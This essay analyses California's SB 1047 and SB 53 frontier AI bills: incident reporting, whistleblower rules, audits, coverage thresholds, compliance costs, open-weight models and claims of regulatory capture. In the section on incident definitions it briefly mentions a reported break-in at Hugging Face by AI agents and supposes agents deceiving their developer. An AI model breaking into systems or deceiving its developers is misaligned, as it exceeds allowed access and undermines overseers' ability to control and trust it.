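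The working group that Newsom set up after the veto explains more of it. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new bill, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, and the group wanted outsiders to have that information.

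### What SB 53 requires instead

Wiener told the committee in July that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. For models it uses internally, it sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

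A developer must keep to what it publishes, though the law sets no minimum standard for any of this. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, described that approach as the basis of the bill, saying that companies define their own safety protocols, make them public and "then they will have to follow them". A company can change its framework, and so could legally weaken its precautions, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

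Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns enough to face the full set of duties.

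The bill was stronger that summer than in its final version. In July the committee added yearly outside audits, to start in 2030, but Wiener had removed them by September, after negotiations with the governor's staff and others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the other changes, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers. One change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

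The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the smaller penalty. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model if it increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury, by which time the warning is much less useful. If a break-in by AI agents like the one reported at Hugging Face injured nobody, their developer would have to report it only if the agents had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

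#### Whistleblowers

Both bills protected employees who report dangers, but SB 53 covers only those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees who discover the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

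SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who helped to assess a model's risks. That could matter to someone like Labenz, who told Calvin and Ball that he had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, under an agreement not to discuss it. He was worried by how few people seemed to be testing it, so he consulted some people in AI safety, and OpenAI removed him from the programme. SB 1047 would probably have protected an outside tester who took such a worry to the Attorney General, though not one who took it to friends in the field. SB 53 dropped the coverage of contractors.

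### Did Calvin change his mind?

At the July hearing on SB 53, Calvin gave his name, said that Encode was a co-sponsor and stated its support, but left the argument for the bill to others. One of the main witnesses was Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who had also joined the 2024 debate with Ball. Newman said that even the people building AI could not predict when catastrophic risks would appear, and that reporting rules and whistleblower protections would supply the missing information. This partly answers Ball's complaint that SB 1047 put law before research, because researchers and legislators can use disclosures to write standards.

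Calvin later defended this approach himself, arguing that transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting can improve safety "without meaningfully increasing restriction". He compared safety measures to the brakes and seatbelts that let people drive fast. He is right that these measures restrict very little. In the Llama example, SB 53 would let Meta publish the model even after finding the danger, as long as its framework allowed this and its disclosures were accurate. But because the measures restrict so little, disclosure makes people safer only if somebody acts on it, whether the company itself, a customer, a legislator or a court.

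It is unclear whether Calvin had changed his mind about liability or only his tactics. Tactics alone would explain the change, because the governor had vetoed the stronger bill and Wiener said he needed the administration's support for the next one. Calvin had also said in 2024 that advocates often have to bring a proposal back several times. On the other hand, he had praised liability for reasons the veto did not address, and he did not mention it in his statement on SB 53 or his later remarks on transparency.

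Calvin may not have seen liability and disclosure as alternatives. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, but it leaves negligence law in place and could make a negligence claim easier to prove. A hospital suing Meta after the attack could use Meta's published risk assessment to show what the company knew, and its framework to show what the company had promised to do.

SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would have broken that connection by shielding developers from liability. In the Llama example, the hospital could have had to bear its own losses even if it could prove that Meta had been careless. Calvin's argument that developers already have a duty of care would then have been much weaker in Illinois, because the duty matters to victims only if they can enforce it.

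### Who checks what developers publish?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises SB 53 for not requiring companies to mitigate risks they know about and for not verifying that they comply. The first criticism is correct unless a company's own framework commits it to act. The second is a little too strong, since the Attorney General can investigate and employees can report violations. But investigations and reports depend on somebody noticing a problem, and no one has the job of looking for one. Encode had promoted the bill in July as a "trust-but-verify" approach, but Wiener later removed the audits that would have provided much of the verification.

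Calvin welcomed OpenAI's support for the yearly audits in Illinois's SB 315, but in 2024 he had been wary of mandatory audits. When Labenz proposed that outsiders test models before release, Calvin liked the idea but predicted that companies would "realistically" hire a firm like Deloitte to go through a checklist. He feared that companies would then treat safety as the auditor's responsibility and stop looking for problems themselves. He also wanted to know who would count as a qualified tester and who would accredit them.

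Ball shared some of this concern. He favoured legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and have no financial ties to the developer, because much of that work breaks the companies' terms of use. They have less reason than a paid auditor to please the company. But a company can refuse to show them its internal records, so they may learn what a released model does but not whether the developer followed its own plan.

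SB 1047 included an audit requirement despite Calvin's doubts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed audits starting in 2028, and the final text moved the date up to 2026. The final text also addressed some of his worries. A state agency would have written rules for the audits, and the Attorney General could have fined auditors who knowingly or recklessly broke them. Calvin's fear of checklists applies at least as much to the Illinois law, because its auditing standards are vague.

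Even a rigorous audit can only check whether a company follows the rules that apply to it. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have assessed whether the developer was meeting its duty of reasonable care, including by putting appropriate safeguards on the model. If the main rule is that a company must follow its own safety plan, Meta could pass the audit with a plan that let it publish the dangerous model with a guardrail it knew was weak.

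## Do these laws burden small developers, protect incumbents or slow innovation?

SB 1047 and SB 53 can directly burden only the developers they cover, and they define those developers differently. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener added the cost test partly to answer critics who feared the bill would hurt startups. Calvin said that any company spending $100 million on one model can afford to test it, whether or not it counts as a startup.

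SB 53 keeps the compute threshold but replaces the cost test with a revenue test. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, respect the whistleblower protections and publish a short report on each new model, with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. The safety framework, the risk summaries and the $1 million penalty apply only to large developers. Legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million shortly before the final vote. According to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by Transformer, that left only the very largest companies above the line, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

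Calvin defended the compute threshold for its clarity, comparing it to a speed limit. If a law instead covered any model that seemed dangerous, all things considered, startups would not know whether it applied to them. Calvin accepted that the threshold would miss some dangerous models, partly because he thought a state could do little about the cheapest ones. If someone can build a dangerous model for $10,000, he said, it will spread regardless of California's liability law. SB 1047 therefore assumed that the most dangerous models would stay expensive. Calvin agreed that the bill would not do much if a breakthrough suddenly made training 10,000 times more efficient.

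### Will the threshold catch small firms?

Ball expected the threshold to cover too many developers. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said it was disingenuous to promise that the bill would affect only big companies, because that would obviously stop being true within five years if the thresholds stayed the same. He also thought compute was a bad measure because developers are always trying to do more with less of it, so a regulator would feel pressure to keep lowering the threshold. Ball said this before Wiener added the $100 million test.

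A rough calculation shows how much that test changed. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Labenz put the going rate for Nvidia's H100 chip at about $4 an hour in 2024, so the run would cost $278 million. If the price fell to $1 an hour, it would cost $69 million.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of a run just over 10^26 operations | SB 1047 | SB 53, revenue up to $500 million | SB 53, revenue above $500 million |
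|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $278 million | Applies | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| $1 | $69 million | Does not apply | Lighter duties | Full duties |

Ball was right that a threshold based on compute alone would reach smaller firms as computing got cheaper. SB 1047's cost test would have created the opposite problem. Once the price of computing fell below about $1.44 an hour, a developer could have trained a model of this size without being covered, even though the model would be no safer. Under SB 53, the firm with the $69 million run is still a frontier developer. California's law could therefore come to cover small firms, as Ball predicted, but they would owe little more than a short report and notice of any serious incident.

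Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales would escape the full duties, however powerful its models. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that opposes the law, says that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The California Chamber of Commerce complained about this in July 2025 and later joined two other trade groups in citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The three groups also quoted a warning from Newsom's working group against thresholds based on the size of the developer.

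The industry argued that SB 1047 threatened small firms, then objected to SB 53 partly because it exempted them. Legislators have to choose between burdening small developers and missing any dangers those developers create. *More on SB 53* concedes that there is a practical case for California's exemption, which arguably keeps the law from protecting incumbents against smaller competitors.

Another worry in the post is that the test counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. About 9,100 American companies sell more than $500 million a year, so a bank or retailer that trained its own frontier model would face the full duties at once. But the post predicts that nearly all such companies will license a model instead, which does not make them frontier developers. A reader questioned this in the comments, because the law counts the original training run when a developer fine-tunes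 an existing model. The post's reading is better, because the definition covers a company that itself trained the model or started the training. Still, a startup that adapts another company's large model might want a lawyer to confirm that reading.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball later proposed a different way to decide which developers a law should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies, whatever the properties of their individual models. For example, the law could apply once a company spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

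They think training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gives better answers when it uses more compute on each question, and that compute doesn't count as training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Training compute is also getting harder to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and legislators have to decide whether to include those operations. Two states with the same threshold could make different choices and so cover different models.

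Some dangers aren't tied to any one model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover how the whole company manages such risks, much as bank regulation does.

Spending is probably a better test than revenue. It would cover the rich laboratory with nothing to sell, and would exclude the firm with the $69 million run unless its other research brought the total to $1 billion. But it would miss dangerous models from developers that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit this, and say they don't have a very good answer for how a government should regulate AI behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread widely. Calvin had conceded much the same about the $10,000 model.

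SB 53 is already close to a compromise they describe, in which a law applies to a company that has both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent a certain amount. California used revenue instead of spending. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires must cover cybersecurity and internal governance, among other things. Ball criticized SB 53 much less harshly than SB 1047. He told Transformer that it would not ease most Americans' worries about AI, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

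### What does compliance cost?

Calvin estimated that SB 1047's precautions would cost a single-digit percentage of what a developer spent on training, or $1 million to $9 million for a $100 million run. He based this on conversations with people who knew what the precautions involved, but he gave no breakdown, so it is best treated as an informed guess. A percentage may also be misleading, because writing a safety plan and hiring people to test for dangerous abilities could cost nearly as much for a $100 million model as for a $1 billion one. If so, the smallest developers covered would bear the heaviest burden for their size.

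SB 53 should cost less, because it sets no minimum standard for testing and lets developers put the required report in documents they already publish. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers were already doing. An endorsement is not a neutral account of costs, but Bullock criticises xAI for publishing a cursory safety plan, which also suggests that a company can comply cheaply. This evidence supports Calvin's claim that the burden is modest, though a plan that costs almost nothing may not improve safety.

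The trade groups had two more specific complaints. They said a company might not know all the facts about an incident within the 15 days allowed for reporting it. They also said a company should get 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a fine of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error. The first complaint is weak because a developer can amend its report later. The second is more reasonable, although the fine depends on how serious the violation is.

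*More on SB 53* identifies the whistleblower rules as its main concern and calls them a potential "layoff shield". An employee facing dismissal could claim retaliation and ask a court to block the dismissal on fairly weak evidence, and the court's order would stay in force while the company appealed. Most of these rules apply to frontier developers of every size, so they are among the few parts of SB 53 that could seriously inconvenience a small developer. But a small developer won't have many employees in the safety jobs the rules cover.

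The largest developers have grown quickly since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. At that rate, Anthropic takes in even Calvin's upper figure of $9 million in about 75 minutes. This growth rules out a crippling burden on Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the law deterred people from starting rivals.

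Kahn also describes a real slowdown, though paperwork didn't cause it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in August while it added safety controls. This partly supports Calvin's case, since precautions that prevented such an incident could save a developer more time than they take. But nothing in SB 53 would clearly have prevented this one.

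### Will companies leave California?

Calvin did not take very seriously the objection that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers. He acknowledged that technology companies have withheld some products from Europe because of its rules, but he thought those disputes were mostly about privacy and competition law. Avoiding SB 1047 would also have been harder than withholding a product, because the company would have had to move its headquarters as well.

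Calvin acknowledged that a company will leave California if complying costs more than the state's customers are worth to it, but he thought SB 1047 came nowhere near that point. SB 53 requires less. A developer that moved its safety staff out of California might avoid the whistleblower rules, but it would gain little else.

### Will China gain?

Calvin found it odd that some people who warned about China also wanted American companies to publish their most powerful models, which Chinese developers could then download. He noted that China also regulates AI strictly, partly to stop chatbots from undermining the regime. He accepted that some rules would be costly enough to need assurances that other countries would adopt them too, but he did not think SB 1047 was one of them, because the leading American companies said they were already taking the precautions it called for.

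Only the last of these replies answers the objection directly. Some people who make the argument may be inconsistent, but that doesn't make it wrong, and a Chinese developer that has to censor its chatbot does not necessarily have to test it for catastrophic risks. Calvin also doubted, in his debate with Ball, that China could compete at the frontier without access to America's best open models. That doubt looks less justified now, because Ball and Ramakrishnan list DeepSeek among the companies that went on to replicate the approach behind o1.

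David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, put the objection more sharply in August 2026, writing that an AI regulator would be like the DMV, with models queuing for approval while China raced ahead. Kahn replies that the United States won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers to wait for a regulator's approval. SB 1047 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have caused delays, but the developer would have judged the risk itself. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model on the day it publishes its report.

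### Will developers stop publishing their models?

Calvin took the objection about open-weight models more seriously. Fei-Fei Li wrote in a letter opposing SB 1047 that developers of open models would have to be able to shut them down. Calvin said this was false, because the bill exempted copies outside the developer's control. But he agreed that a developer that publishes its model could find it harder to meet the duty of reasonable care, since anyone can then remove the safeguards.

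Ball called the bill "a legislated gradual death of open source AI". He expected it to spare existing models and perhaps the next generation, but to make later ones effectively unlawful as they grew more capable. Calvin partly agreed. He said that developers could not publish models above some level of ability unless somebody invented a way to make the safeguards hard to remove. He thought this would affect few releases, because it would apply only if a model cost more than $100 million, tests showed that it could cause a catastrophe, and the developer had no safe way to publish it. He also expected the best open model below that cost threshold to keep improving every year.

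Both predictions could have come true. Few models would have been affected at first, but if abilities kept growing, they would have included the best open models of each generation. Whether that counts as the death of open-source AI depends on how much researchers and startups need the best model, and how much they can do with the next best one.

Calvin said he respected one critic, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who wants everyone to be able to use, study and improve the technology. By Calvin's account, Howard does not deny that the risks could be real, but believes that a model's weights are a list of numbers and that a government should never stop anyone from publishing a list of numbers. Calvin, who once spent a summer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said he understood the appeal of such a firm rule. But he could not accept it for numbers that could shut down the electric grid,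 and compared calling weights a list of numbers to calling plutonium just a combination of molecules.

That comparison doesn't quite answer Howard, because plutonium, unlike model weights, can't be published. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code, though it also said the government could sometimes regulate code because of what it does. A court might treat model weights the same way, or it might decide that they are less like speech because humans can't read them. Not all supporters of open models agreed with Howard. Calvin said that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the bill was reasonable.

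SB 53 largely avoids this dispute because it does not stop anyone from publishing a model, but it has a drafting problem. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and *More on SB 53* asks whether this includes changes made by strangers, whom the developer may be unable to identify. The duty arises when a developer deploys the new version, so it probably does not cover strangers' changes, though one more sentence in the law would have removed the doubt.

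### Who benefits?

Some critics said the leading laboratories had secretly written SB 1047 to keep out competitors. Calvin called this "100% false". He said Wiener became worried about AI after talking to people in San Francisco and then looked for organisations to help him write a bill. Ball believed Calvin about the motive but said laws should be judged by their effects. He thought the bill would undoubtedly help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which keep their models closed, and hurt most startups and Meta, whose strategy relied on openness.

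Ball also objected to the bill's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, because fees and fines from AI companies would have funded it. He thought this created a risk of capture, and saw the same risk in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also collects fees from the companies it oversees. Wiener later removed the division, partly to save money and partly because Anthropic had doubts about it. This resolved Ball's complaint about funding but also showed that a leading developer could influence the bill.

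Most incumbents did not want SB 1047, which counts against the claim that it would have protected them. Google opposed it, as did TechNet and Chamber of Progress, trade groups whose members included Google and Meta. OpenAI worked to weaken it. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed it, on behalf of what they called "Little Tech", though two AI startups, Imbue and Notion, supported it. Anthropic was neutral while it negotiated, and got many of the amendments it wanted.

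This is good evidence against a plot by the industry, but it doesn't settle Ball's point about the effects of regulation. A company can oppose a rule that costs it money and still gain if the rule costs its rivals more. Ball's argument is strongest for open-weight models, because Meta would have borne a risk that competitors with closed models would not. It is weaker for startups, because the cost test exempted nearly all of them, and those that built on Meta's models would have suffered only if Meta had stopped publishing its best models.

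Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 revived the accusation. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused the company the following month of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to an essay on the dangers of AI by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Axios asked in *New AI battle* whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House's AI team also came from wealthy technology interests.

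Sacks's charge does not fit SB 53 well. Three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it only after it had passed the Senate. Startups are exempt from the full duties, which fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2026 that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Other large companies did not see SB 53 as helping them, either. Chamber of Progress opposed it, TechNet wanted it amended, and OpenAI asked Newsom to excuse developers that had signed up to a European code or a federal safety agreement.

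But Anthropic did stand to gain from SB 53, which required its competitors to publish safety plans and test results, as Anthropic already did. Anthropic called this "a level playing field", and it also prevents rivals from saving money by doing less. Calvin had described this pattern in 2024, using Mark Zuckerberg as his example. He said that companies asking for regulation often want the government to "mandate for the rest of the industry what I am doing now" and then let them certify their own compliance. SB 53 came fairly close to that arrangement once its audit requirement was removed.

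None of this harms startups as long as the exemption lasts. The federal FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the California Legislature said in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. If the Legislature extends the full duties to those companies, they will have to pay for work that Anthropic and its largest rivals can afford much more easily.
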